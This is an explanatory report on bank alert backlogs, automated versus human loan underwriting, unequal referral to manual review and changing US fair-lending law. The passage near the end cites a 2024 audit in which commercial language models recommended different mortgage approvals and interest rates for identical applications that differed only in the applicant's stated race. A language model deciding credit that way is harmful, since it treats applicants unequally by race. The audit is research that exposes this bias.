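EY's *Are alert backlogs hiding financial crime?* argues that managers in many banks judge success by how quickly staff close alerts, and that backlogs return after a clean-up because investigators still receive more alerts than they can handle. EY sells outsourced alert review, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but the arithmetic supports the second point. A queue cleared by temporary staff will grow again if the permanent team still receives more cases than it can review.

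### First-come and risk-ranked queues

Many banks review alerts in the order they arrive. Consilient, which sells risk-scoring software, objects that analysts then spend time on old, harmless alerts while serious ones wait, according to FinTech Global. The alternative is to score each alert and review the riskiest first.

The difference is large when a team cannot keep up. Suppose again that a team receives 1,200 referrals a day and reviews 828, but that the referrals are now alerts. Suppose also that 12 per cent of the 828 highest-scoring alerts are productive, and only 2 per cent of the other 372. If the team worked in order of arrival, it would find about 74 productive alerts a day, many of them late. If it worked in order of risk, it would find about 99, all on the day they arrived.

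However, the lowest-ranked alerts never reach the front, because new higher-ranked ones arrive each morning. About seven productive alerts a day would go unread indefinitely. In effect, the bank automatically closes alerts below a cut-off set by the size of its team, though nobody has decided that those alerts are safe to ignore. If criminals adopt a method that the scoring model does not recognise, the resulting alerts may all rank this low, in which case the model will get no examples of it to learn from.

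The FCA found similar problems at Monzo, a British app-based bank. Banks must take extra care with politically exposed persons, people whose public positions make them a corruption risk. Monzo at times had a backlog in checking customers flagged as such, and it did not check potential or "low risk" ones at all unless a transaction alert also came up. At times it also ignored negative news reports about personal customers unless there was another warning sign, because its news screening produced so many false matches.

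A bank can move alerts to the front of the queue once they reach a certain age. This works if the team has enough capacity overall and the queue is only temporarily long. If 372 more alerts arrive each day than the team can review, old alerts will gradually take up all the reviewers' time, and the team will be back to reviewing alerts in order of arrival. The bank can also set aside some reviews for a random sample of low-ranked alerts. Five per cent of the team's time would cover about 41 of these a day, enough to show within a few weeks whether the productive share is really about 2 per cent or much higher.

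### Cash App's alert backlog

Block, formerly called Square, owns the US payment app Cash App. Block's backlog of monitoring alerts awaiting review grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* of April 2025.

The order gives two causes. Block failed to predict how customer growth would affect the number of alerts and the staff it needed, and its new monitoring tools raised more alerts. The law firm Willkie's summary, *New York imposes $40 million penalty on Cash App’s owner* (2025), links the failings to the company's rapid growth in 2019 and 2020. If each person reviewed 18 alerts a day, 169,000 alerts would take about 38 people a year, and real investigations may well take longer.

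Block's own procedures gave analysts 60 days from an alert to review it and recommend whether to file a suspicious activity report. The department found that, for reports from between February 2021 and September 2022, an average of 129 days passed between the alert and the report. Block filed some reports more than a year after the alert. It took an average of 70 days to begin an investigation, so if the two averages cover the same alerts, more than half of the delay came before the investigation began.

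The department concluded that the delays had let potentially illicit activity continue. Other weaknesses made this worse. Block put customers on a denylist after reporting them, but it did not stop people from opening limited accounts with the same phone number, email address or device as someone on the list. One report covered 91 people with 16,811 accounts between them. Block also had no risk analysis to support some of its thresholds for Bitcoin transfers. For one data supplier, its system raised an alert only if more than 1 per cent of the receiving wallet's exposure was to wallets connected with terrorism, and it blocked the transfer automatically only above 10 per cent.

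Block agreed to pay New York $40 million and to hire an independent monitor for at least a year. The monitor's tasks include checking Block's plans for preventing new alert backlogs. The penalty covered the backlog along with failings in customer checks, cybersecurity and consumer disclosures. The department credited Block with cooperating, hiring more compliance staff and spending heavily to clear the backlog. Claims Journal's *Jack Dorsey’s Block to Pay New York $40 Million* (2025) reports that the company did not admit to the findings. Three months earlier, Block had agreed to pay $80 million to 48 other state regulators over its money-laundering controls, according to CSBS's *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App*.

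### Slow and superficial reviews at European banks

Recent British and European cases mostly concern late or poor reviews rather than a backlog that a regulator has counted. At Nationwide, much of the delay was built into the process. Its software raised alerts once a month, based on the previous month's activity, and staff then had 20 working days to review each one. A review could come almost two months after the transaction, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out. One customer received £26 million in eight days. Even a team with no backlog could not have started on that alert until weeks later, when the money could already have been moved.

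Monzo's staff could close an alert as "undecided" when they saw something unusual but could not explain why it was suspicious. In the first half of 2019, 45 per cent of its alerts ended that way. An outside expert later examined 30 cases that Monzo had not escalated and disagreed with the outcome of 14. Eight of them had not been adequately considered and could have been sent for further investigation. The reviewers had too little guidance, and the system did not show them which transaction had triggered the alert. The FCA does not attribute these problems to time pressure. However, a bank that measured only its queue would have counted all of these alerts as finished.

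Other regulators have punished similar failings. Willkie's *Dutch regulator imposes €2.6 million fine on online bank for AML failures* (2025) covers four cases in which Bunq monitored suspicious transactions inadequately, or investigated them too superficially or not at all. In Germany, N26 was fined €9.2 million because it systematically filed reports late during 2022, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *N26 fined €9.2m in Germany for late report filings*.

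A shortage of staff can also affect the monitoring software. AMLP Forum's *CSSF Luxembourg fines Rakuten Europe Bank €185,000 for persistent AML failings* describes a bank whose monitoring rules were out of date and did not cover all transactions. After some employees left, the bank could no longer configure the rules properly. Such a bank might have a short queue only because its software was not raising the alerts it should.

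## Automated credit approval and what underwriters add

A lender gains nothing from human review if its underwriters decide no better than the software would alone, even if they clear the review queue every day. Researchers have tested whether underwriters do better on car loans, trade credit and small-business loans. Mortgage lending has the most formal rules for referral, but the main experiments involved other types of credit.

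### What mortgage software sends back

A mortgage lender enters the applicant's income, debts, savings and loan details into Desktop Underwriter, and the software returns one of four recommendations. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* lists them as Approve/Eligible, Approve/Ineligible, Refer with Caution and Out of Scope. Approve/Ineligible means the risk is acceptable but the loan breaks another of Fannie Mae's rules, such as its limit on loan size. Out of Scope means the software cannot assess that kind of application.

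The recommendation comes with a findings report, a list of messages that help the lender process and close the loan. Some messages appear only with an approval or only with a Refer with Caution. "Red flag" messages point to possible inconsistencies in the file. Fannie Mae warns that the documents the software requests may not be enough for every borrower, so an underwriter still has to check an approved loan. Fannie Mae's *Accuracy of DU Data, DU Tolerances, and Errors in the Credit Report* (2019) also requires the data in the system to match the loan as it closed.

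A Refer with Caution result usually reflects several risks at once. A small deposit, a patchy credit history and high debt payments might each be acceptable alone, but Fannie Mae considers a loan that combines them more likely to end in serious delinquency than an approved one. The lender can correct any wrong data and resubmit, decline the application, or underwrite it manually. *Module 2*, a training page on Desktop Underwriter, explains that manual underwriting considers the same factors as the software: the borrower's deposit, credit history, savings and income, and how these combine.

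Freddie Mac's *Methods of underwriting* (2017) describes how Loan Prospector, now called Loan Product Advisor, gives its Accept or Caution on a Feedback Certificate. With an Accept, the lender does not have to judge whether the combined risks are excessive. If the lender meets some further conditions, it also no longer has to guarantee to Freddie Mac that the borrower is creditworthy. A lender that breaches such a guarantee may have to buy the loan back.

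After a Caution, a lender that still wants to sell the loan to Freddie Mac must generally underwrite it manually. According to the older guide text, such a loan is unlikely to meet the requirements. Freddie Mac's *Tips for Reviewing Caution Mortgages* is more encouraging and tells lenders that a Caution is not a rejection. For loans that come close to an Accept, Freddie Mac sends messages when a reasonable change to income, down payment or reserves could make one more likely.

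Whether a person then reconsiders the application depends on the lender. The mortgage company UHM requires an Accept for its standard Freddie Mac loans and does not permit manual underwriting, so an applicant who gets a Caution has to change the application or try another product or lender.

### Faster decisions on other loans

Software often makes the final decision on a card or a personal loan, because no one has to value a home and the lender does not need to satisfy Fannie Mae's rules before it can sell the loan. Upstart, for example, fully automates a much smaller share of its home loans than of its other loans. Car lenders also have reason to decide quickly, because they compete for borrowers whom dealers send them and can lose a loan by answering slowly. Small-business lending varies more, since a firm's accounts may be a poor guide to its prospects.

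Faster processing does not seem to have made mortgages riskier. *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2018) compared technology-based lenders with other US mortgage lenders between 2010 and 2016, when the technology-based lenders' market share grew from 2 to 8 per cent. They processed applications about 20 per cent faster, after adjusting for differences in loans, borrowers and places, and their loans did not default more often. They also expanded lending more readily when demand rose, which suggests that staff shortages held them back less.

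Fuster and colleagues used confidential federal data to measure the time from application to the lender's decision or other final action. They counted only six technology-based lenders by 2016, none of them a bank. They compared whole businesses, so their results don't isolate the effect of removing an underwriter. Many traditional lenders already used Desktop Underwriter or Loan Prospector, and much of the difference in speed probably came from online applications and faster document handling.

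### Car loans assigned at random to people or software

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compared underwriters directly with software. It studied one of the ten largest car lenders in the US, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013 while keeping its underwriters. The lender randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to an underwriter or the software. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

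The underwriters' loans earned an average profit of 26.4 per cent. The software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2 per cent. Their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 6.8 per cent, which implies that nearly a quarter of the underwriters' loans defaulted and that many of these borrowers were risky. Some of the profits were estimates because the loans had years left to run, but the software's advantage was about the same among the 82,000 loans that had already ended.

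The software also set interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average, so part of the extra profit came from borrowers paying more. A lender that charges more may make fewer loans, so higher profit per loan doesn't guarantee higher total profit.

One reason for the gap was that the underwriters had an incentive to win business. The lender restricted loans to high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125 per cent of the car's value, and it charged them more. To beat competing lenders, an underwriter could offer a risky borrower a better price on a loan just below that limit. The underwriters' loans just below the limit did go to riskier borrowers, at lower rates, than the software's. After three years, the software's loans in that range had a default rate 8 points lower and a profit 7.5 points higher than the underwriters' loans. The lender might have closed some of this gap by changing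 how it rewarded underwriters.

The other reason was that people did worse on complicated loans. Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by how large the error in predicting default was likely to be. The software's advantage grew with complexity. It was 4.1 points of profit among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores, and 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest. The 2025 version of *Rise of the Machines* describes people and software as performing similarly on simple, low-risk loans.

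These underwriters compared worst with the software on difficult files, which is awkward for lenders that refer such files to underwriters. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liu (2022) found something similar at a Chinese small-business lender. Its loan officers used fewer pieces of information than a machine-learning model and gave too much attention to the most striking ones.

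### Letting lenders adjust a recommendation

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested whether people improve on a model when they can change its recommendation. The 428 lenders in the study were suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. The firm Credit2B gave each lender a score and a recommended credit limit for every customer. In November 2018, it gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders an on-screen slider to raise or lower the limit if they had information the model lacked.

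The slider widened the gap between what lenders lent and what the model recommended, which grew 18 per cent more than in the other group. Lenders with the slider shifted credit towards customers with weaker scores without lending more in total. Even so, the share of their lending that became overdue over the next two months fell 13 per cent more than in the other group, and they sent fewer debts to collection agencies.

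The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no accounts on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For public companies, and for private ones with social media accounts, lenders with the slider did no better than those without it, possibly because the model already had enough information about those firms. The researchers chose these groups for reasons drawn from earlier research, but they did not register a plan beforehand, which makes a chance result more likely.

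Lenders with the slider had worse payment results from customers that many suppliers competed for, possibly because they accepted more risk to win sales. Orders from these customers grew 68 per cent more than they did for lenders without the slider. That is a surprisingly large effect for a new on-screen control, and the order figures rely partly on customers' own projections. A lender would need to track both late payments and sales to weigh any benefit from the extra orders against the losses.

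The experiment compared more discretion with less and had no group in which the model decided alone. Many lenders without the slider could already depart from the model's recommendations, sometimes with a manager's approval. The system did not save the slider adjustments, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent. Two months is a short time to judge credit, even for trade debts that customers usually pay quickly.

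### Knowing when to disagree

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The experiment varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone.

Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already accurate, and the gains came from correcting a fairly small number of mistakes. Evaluators did best when they noticed that a recommendation seemed to contradict the factors the algorithm highlighted, such as a refusal for an applicant with steady income and prompt repayment. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons barely changed how often they disagreed with it, but their disagreements were more often right. They refused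 fewer good applicants, without a significant rise in bad approvals. When evaluators disagreed too often, however, their decisions got worse.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) found that evaluators at a large Asian microloan company improved most when they had both plenty of information and an explanation from the model. Lu and Zhang suggest that the combination prompted evaluators to think again and notice connections they had overlooked. An underwriter who sees only a score and the word "refer" lacks both the detailed information and the explanation.

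### Loan officers with the final say

Chen and colleagues studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, that had gone back to having people make lending decisions. Software decided every application from 2021 until mid-2023. A 24 per cent cap on interest rates then made it harder to charge risky borrowers enough to cover losses, and stronger competition pushed the company to lend to a wider range of businesses. It hired experienced loan officers to make the final decisions.

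The software now recommends approval or denial, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee handling the application. The officer then decides and records the reasons.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The software had recommended denying 61 per cent of them. On average, the officers lent more than the software recommended, at lower rates and for longer. Their loans made an average profit of 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the software's recommendations. The average difference was only about 0.2 per cent of the amount lent, and the officers' changes reduced profit on about 43 per cent of loans.

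The estimate probably overstates what the officers add. It assumes that a borrower would have been just as likely to default on the software's terms, and it counts only an interbank interest rate as the cost of any extra money lent. If an officer lends 120,000 yuan for a year at 15 per cent where the software recommended 100,000 at 17 per cent, the loan earns 18,000 yuan in interest instead of 17,000, so the officer seems to add 1,000 yuan before funding costs. But the company could have lent the extra 20,000 yuan to someone else at 17 per cent and earned 3,400. The officer's larger loan is an improvement only if the company had few other good borrowers.

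The records also leave out applicants whom the company refused, because Chinese privacy rules prevent it from keeping their data. The company says officers rarely refused applicants whom the software had approved. The study therefore provides much more evidence about officers who overrule a denial than about officers who stop a bad loan.

The differences between loans are more informative than the average because the same assumptions apply to every loan. The table shows, in percentage points of the amount lent, how the officers' contribution differed when each condition was present.

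| Condition | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|
| Notes mention support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | +0.22 |
| Approval during the busiest hours of the day | −0.23 |
| Officer asked for information the software had already processed | −0.48 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 |
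| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.00 |
| Borrower also had loans from other institutions | −1.47 |

These are correlations, and some have more than one explanation. Chen and colleagues treat repeat requests for information as a sign that an officer distrusts the software, but officers may also ask for documents when a case looks doubtful.

### When a person's information helps

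The studies compared different things, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

| Study | What it compared | What people could contribute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | A person or software | Their own reading of the application | Software did better |
| Costello and colleagues | A model with less or more human discretion | Knowledge of the customer | More discretion helped with little-known firms |
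| Wang and colleagues | A person, an algorithm, or both together | Spotting errors in the algorithm's reasons | Both together did best |
| Chen and colleagues | Officers' final terms and the software's recommended terms | An interview with the applicant | Officers did slightly better on average |

The car-loan experiment shows that software can replace an underwriter profitably, at least where the underwriter is under pressure to win loans. It doesn't show that decisions would get worse if an underwriter saw the software's answer and changed it only occasionally. In the other studies, people started from a good recommendation, so they could improve on it even if they would have done worse alone.

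People helped most when they knew something missing from the data. One officer in Zhejiang noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. A model given only the debt figures may misclassify a temporary expense as a sign of a business in trouble. A self-employed applicant's income may have dropped for one year because she closed her shop to move premises. An underwriter can ask about the move, check the lease and judge whether the earlier income is likely to return.

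An underwriter may have no more to add on a complicated file than on a simple one. If a borrower has six debts and the software has accurate records of all six, the underwriter has to weigh the same facts without the thousands of earlier cases that the software draws on.

Models also perform worse on types of applicants who are rare in their training data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a lender who overrules an uncertain refusal could help such applicants by supplying the missing context. But an override can turn an uncertain approval into a refusal, which may harm the same groups. The paper notes that a few decision-makers can recognise cases where data are sparse and outperform the model, but no one has found a reliable way to identify those people in advance.

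Discretion adds noise when different people would treat the same applicant differently for no good reason. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, the spread in lenders' adjustments for the same customer in the same month was more than three times the average adjustment. The researchers take this as a sign that lenders were using private information. Lenders acting on hunches would also have disagreed, but the drop in late payments suggests that at least some of them knew something useful.

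### Tracking whether overrides pay

A lender can't tell whether changing the software's recommendation helped unless it has recorded that recommendation. The record should also include the final decision, the reason, and any change to the amount, rate or term. Underwriters in the car-loan experiment charged less than the software, and officers in Zhejiang lent more, so a log of only reversed approvals and refusals would have missed much of what they changed.

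Low-side overrides, which approve applicants whom the score would refuse, are the easier kind to judge because the lender can see whether those borrowers repay. In the earlier example, a repaid loan earns $600, a default loses $6,000 and a review costs $40. Suppose underwriters read 1,000 files below the cut-off and approve 200 loans, of which 12 default. The 188 repaid loans earn $112,800 and the defaults lose $72,000, leaving $40,800. The reviews cost $40,000, so the overrides gain only $800, and one more default would turn that gain into a loss of $5,800.

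The default rate on those overrides is 6 per cent, below the 9.1 per cent at which this lender breaks even on a loan, but that comparison leaves out the time underwriters spent reading 800 files without changing the decision. The lender could improve the result by finding out which reasons for an override tend to work and sending underwriters only the files where one of those reasons is likely to apply.

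Loans that underwriters approve may default less often than the score predicted because the model overstated everyone's risk, not because the underwriters were skilful. The lender can test this by approving a small random sample from the same score range without review, although it will lose money on some of those loans. If the sample also defaults at about 6 per cent, the lender should correct the model or move its cut-off.

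High-side overrides, in which underwriters refuse applicants whom the score would approve, are harder to judge because the lender never sees how those applicants would have repaid. The lender can use a random holdout, in which the software alone decides a randomly chosen share of the referred files and underwriters decide the rest. It should compare the two groups on profit per application, after review costs, because underwriters can lower the default rate by refusing almost everyone.

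For such a comparison, a lender needs about 2,550 loans in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the default rate from 8 to 6 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Officers in the Zhejiang study approved an average of 792 loans each in 2024. A lender with similar volumes could judge its team after a year, but a single officer's results would mostly be too uncertain to justify a bonus or a dismissal.

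Bonuses can also change how officers override the software. In July 2024 the Zhejiang lender began to give the default rate of an officer's past approvals the same weight as the number of approvals when setting bonuses. Officers' knowledge of family support and business prospects then added more to profit, and personal ties and pressure to keep up with colleagues did less harm. But the losses linked to fatigue and distrust of the software grew. Officers whose bonuses depend on defaults may work harder to find useful facts, but they may also become more reluctant to accept a sound recommendation from the software.

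## Who is sent to manual review, and disparities between groups

Human review is a burden on applicants as well as lenders. An applicant in the referral band has to wait, may have to find payslips or explain an old debt, and depends on the judgement of whichever underwriter opens the file. Some give up, and others lose the car or house they wanted to buy. If one group is referred more often than another, it bears more of this burden, even if the lender eventually approves both groups at the same rate.

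Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) analysed a survey of recent mortgage borrowers in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to have redone paperwork because of processing delays, and 4 to 5 points more likely to have postponed the closing. Overall, 16 per cent of borrowers postponed it. The survey covered only people who got a mortgage, so it missed anyone who gave up, and it did not distinguish manual review from other causes of delay.

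Referral can also help an applicant, such as someone with little credit history who can show an underwriter years of rent payments.

### How thin credit files lead to more referrals

A thin credit file, one with few accounts or a short history, gives a lender little information about the applicant. A well-calibrated model will tend to predict close to average risk, because the file contains little evidence that the risk is higher or lower. If average risk lies inside the referral band, the lender will often send people with thin files to manual review.

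Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply to the lender in the earlier example, which refers applicants with a predicted risk between 2.7 and 17.0 per cent. In each group, 80 people would default. Most people in group A have full credit files, while many in group B have thin ones. As before, the underwriter approves 90 per cent of the applicants who would repay and 40 per cent of those who would default.

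| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approvals (2% risk) | 700 | 400 |
| Referrals (8% risk) | 200 | 550 |
| Automatic refusals (50% risk in A, 56% in B) | 100 | 50 |
| Approvals after review | 172 | 473 |
| All approvals | 872 | 873 |

The predictions are accurate for both groups, and the lender approves about 87 per cent of each. But people in group B are nearly three times as likely to have to wait for an underwriter.

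If a tenth of the referred applicants in each group give up before they get a decision, about 855 people in group A end up with a loan, compared with 826 in group B. This creates a gap of almost three percentage points, although neither the software nor the underwriter treated the groups differently. Comparing applicants with the same score would not reveal the gap, because the software refers everyone with a predicted risk of 8 per cent, whichever group they are in.

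Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much less accurately a widely used credit score predicts default for some groups of mortgage applicants. They used records on 50 million people from TransUnion, a US credit bureau. Their main measure was the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays. This chance was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for people on low incomes. To include applicants whom lenders had refused, the researchers checked whether people fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

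Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and gave smaller groups more weight, but neither step did much to close the gap, even with machine learning on 219 variables. Features of the credit files, such as few loans, a short history or past defaults, explained about half of the gap.

The researchers also modeled mortgage lenders' decisions, with random error in scores 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. Making the scores equally precise reduced differences in approval rates by up to half. These are simulated approvals rather than observed referrals, and the researchers inferred race from names and addresses. The disadvantage may also persist, because people who cannot get credit cannot build a record of repaying it.

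Using more information about applicants would address the cause more directly than a new model would. Bhutta and colleagues note that Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter now considers rent payments, which it did not during their study period. A lender could also ask for bank statements at the start, so that fewer applicants with thin files need a separate review.

### Mortgage decisions by software and by people

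Bhutta and colleagues examined nearly 9 million US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. The underwriting software cannot use race, but it withheld a recommendation to approve from 14 per cent of Black applicants and 5 per cent of White applicants. These are the closest figures in these studies to referral rates. Lenders refused about 60 per cent of applications without a recommendation and 7 per cent of those with one.

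Overall, lenders refused 18 per cent of Black applicants and 8 per cent of White applicants. The software's recommendations accounted for about half of the gap. Once the researchers also adjusted for credit scores, debts, deposits, incomes and other differences, a gap of 2 percentage points remained. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points. Human overrides contributed to the gap, as lenders were more likely to refuse applicants whom the software recommended if they were from a minority, and to approve applicants whom it did not recommend if they were White.

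The remaining gap does not necessarily reflect discrimination. The software itself was 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend Black applicants than White applicants with the same characteristics in the researchers' data. Since the software did not have data on race, it must have used other information that the researchers lacked, such as savings. The remaining gap was also largest at lenders that were strict with White applicants, and close to zero at the least strict lenders.

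However, lenders often attributed the extra refusals to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Some of those applicants may have received less help with their paperwork. The study also excluded withdrawn and unfinished applications, so it would not have counted people who gave up, like those in the example above.

*Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes* (Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu, 2026) provides evidence that a loan officer's effort matters. Mortgage applications arrive steadily through the month, but about half of loans close in the final week, when many loan officers are under pressure to meet monthly targets. The unexplained approval gap for Black applicants fell from 2.4 percentage points at the start of the month to about zero by the end. Neither the applicants' measured credit quality nor the software's recommendations explained the change.

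The gap narrowed by 25 to 35 per cent more among loan officers who had made relatively few loans in previous months. Loans to Black applicants in the last week were relatively less likely to default, so officers do not seem to have met their targets by approving bad loans. Giacoletti and colleagues suggest that applications from Black borrowers more often need corrections to paperwork, property valuations or credit reports, and that officers work harder on them when they need another loan to meet their targets.

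The data include the date each loan closed but not the date the lender approved it. Some of the change could therefore reflect when borrowers chose to close, or which applications took longest to finish. The researchers estimate that borrowers' own reasons for closing late explain less than half of the narrowing, and probably about a quarter.

### Whether automation narrows the gaps

The best evidence that automation can remove human bias comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, through which private lenders made government-guaranteed loans to US businesses during the pandemic. Loan size depended on the firm's payroll, and lenders faced almost no credit risk. But they received far more applications than they could handle and had to choose whom to serve first. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) reports that 26.5 per cent of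 the loans from highly automated online lenders went to Black-owned firms, compared with 3.3 per cent of those from small banks.

That comparison could reflect where firms chose to apply, but two other tests support the same conclusion. When some smaller banks switched to automated processing during the programme, the share of their loans that went to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points relative to comparable banks, from a starting level of 4.4 per cent. The increase was 4.3 points after adjusting for loan size, location and other firm characteristics.

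The other test used about 280,000 applications that Lendio, an online marketplace, distributed among lenders almost at random. Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than similar firms to get a loan at conventional lenders, but there was no gap at online lenders. Black-owned firms whose applications went to conventional lenders were also 5.8 percentage points more likely to end up with no loan from any lender.

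Automation made more difference in areas with more racial hostility, which suggests that it removed some prejudice. It also made small loans cheaper to process and helped lenders reach places with few bank branches. The study measured access to loans, and the software handled tasks such as payroll checks, so it provides little evidence about whether automated credit scores are fair.

Online lending has had less consistent effects on prices. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) estimates that Black and Latino mortgage borrowers together pay over $450 million more in interest each year than other borrowers with equivalent risk. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about the same at online lenders as at other lenders, but online lenders had smaller gaps on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Bhutta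 and colleagues found unexplained differences in interest rates of only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points in 2018 and 2019.

An earlier version of the pricing study also covered approvals. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, in-person lenders refused minority applicants about 6 per cent more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that the published study's approval estimates do not account for credit scores. When they included those scores in their own analysis, the unexplained approval gap for Black applicants was 1.9 percentage points larger at online lenders than at others.

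Automation can also carry existing disadvantages into the decision, as the thin-file example shows. *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, compared traditional models of mortgage default with machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning, and differences in interest rates between groups grew in a simulated market. On approvals, Bhutta and colleagues cite the paper as showing that better models could slightly narrow gaps in refusals, while Blattner and Nelson cite an earlier version as a warning that machine learning could reduce approvals for disadvantaged groups. Both could be true if approvals fell even further for everyone else.

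Language models may add a more direct form of bias. In a 2024 audit, Bowen, Price and colleagues gave several commercial models real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's stated race. The models recommended different approvals and interest rates for otherwise identical applications from Black and White applicants. Those models are now old, and a lender would not normally tell its software an applicant's race, but a model could still infer it from names or addresses.

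The two sets of findings largely concern different tasks. Automating document checks and queue order gives staff fewer chances to favour some applicants, but automating the prediction of default does not fill gaps in a credit file. A lender could therefore reduce bias in processing while still referring far more people from one group.

### Measuring each stage

In the example, a lender that compares only final approval rates would see no difference between the two groups until applicants began to give up. To find where a gap begins, the lender needs figures for each group at every stage.

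| Stage | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Before the application | Share of people who start a form or have a credit check but never apply |
| Software decision | Rates of approval, referral and refusal, with the reasons |
| Review queue | Typical and longest waits, and the number of document requests |
| Withdrawal | Share of applicants who leave before a decision |
| Underwriter's decision | Overrides in each direction, by reviewer and week of the month |
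| Terms | Interest rate, fees and amount |
| Final outcome | Share of all original applicants who get a loan, and later defaults |

The lender should calculate each gap between groups before and after adjusting for risk. The adjusted figure helps show whether staff treat similar files differently, while the unadjusted figure shows how many people bear the burden of review, including those who have middling scores because their files contain little credit history.

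Lenders that do not record race can estimate it from names and addresses, as Blattner and Nelson did, but mistakes in the estimates will obscure real differences. Small samples also make differences hard to detect. A lender needs about 1,100 applicants in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between referral rates of 20 and 25 per cent.

If approved borrowers from one group default less often on average, the lender may have held that group to a higher standard, or the group may just include more very safe borrowers. Comparing default rates among borrowers close to the approval cut-off is more informative.

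### Disparate-impact law in US lending

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, such as by sending every Black applicant to manual review. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group and has no legitimate business justification. If one group is referred more often because more of its applicants have little credit history, that would usually raise a question of disparate impact.

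The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out how it applies. From 1977 the regulation referred to an "effects test" for disparate impact, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then removed the test from Regulation B in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), by the law firm Husch Blackwell.

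The CFPB argues that the Act does not mention disparate impact or use the kind of language about effects found in other statutes. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* explains that the CFPB believes the original test rested only on the Act's legislative history. The National Consumer Law Center says the change contradicts 50 years of decisions by Congress, courts and regulators.

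Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second challenge, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Federal enforcement changed before the rule took effect. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it was now looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

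Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims because the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act allows them. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the new rule will matter most for credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some business lending. Federal protection against disparate impact is therefore now weakest in these markets, where automation is most common.

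State laws still apply to all these loans. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Setting a different cut-off for each race would raise that problem, but a lender could accept rent records from every applicant with a thin file without considering anyone's race.

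## Instant insurance policies and language-model agents in underwriting

A life insurer may wait decades to learn that it misjudged an applicant's health, whereas a lender usually finds out about a borrower within a few years. US life insurers nevertheless sell many policies without the blood test and medical examination they once required, and they have found ways to check those decisions before claims arrive. AIG, a large US insurer of businesses, now uses language-model agents to prepare underwriting decisions, but its published figures are mostly about speed and volume.

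### Which applicants skip the medical tests

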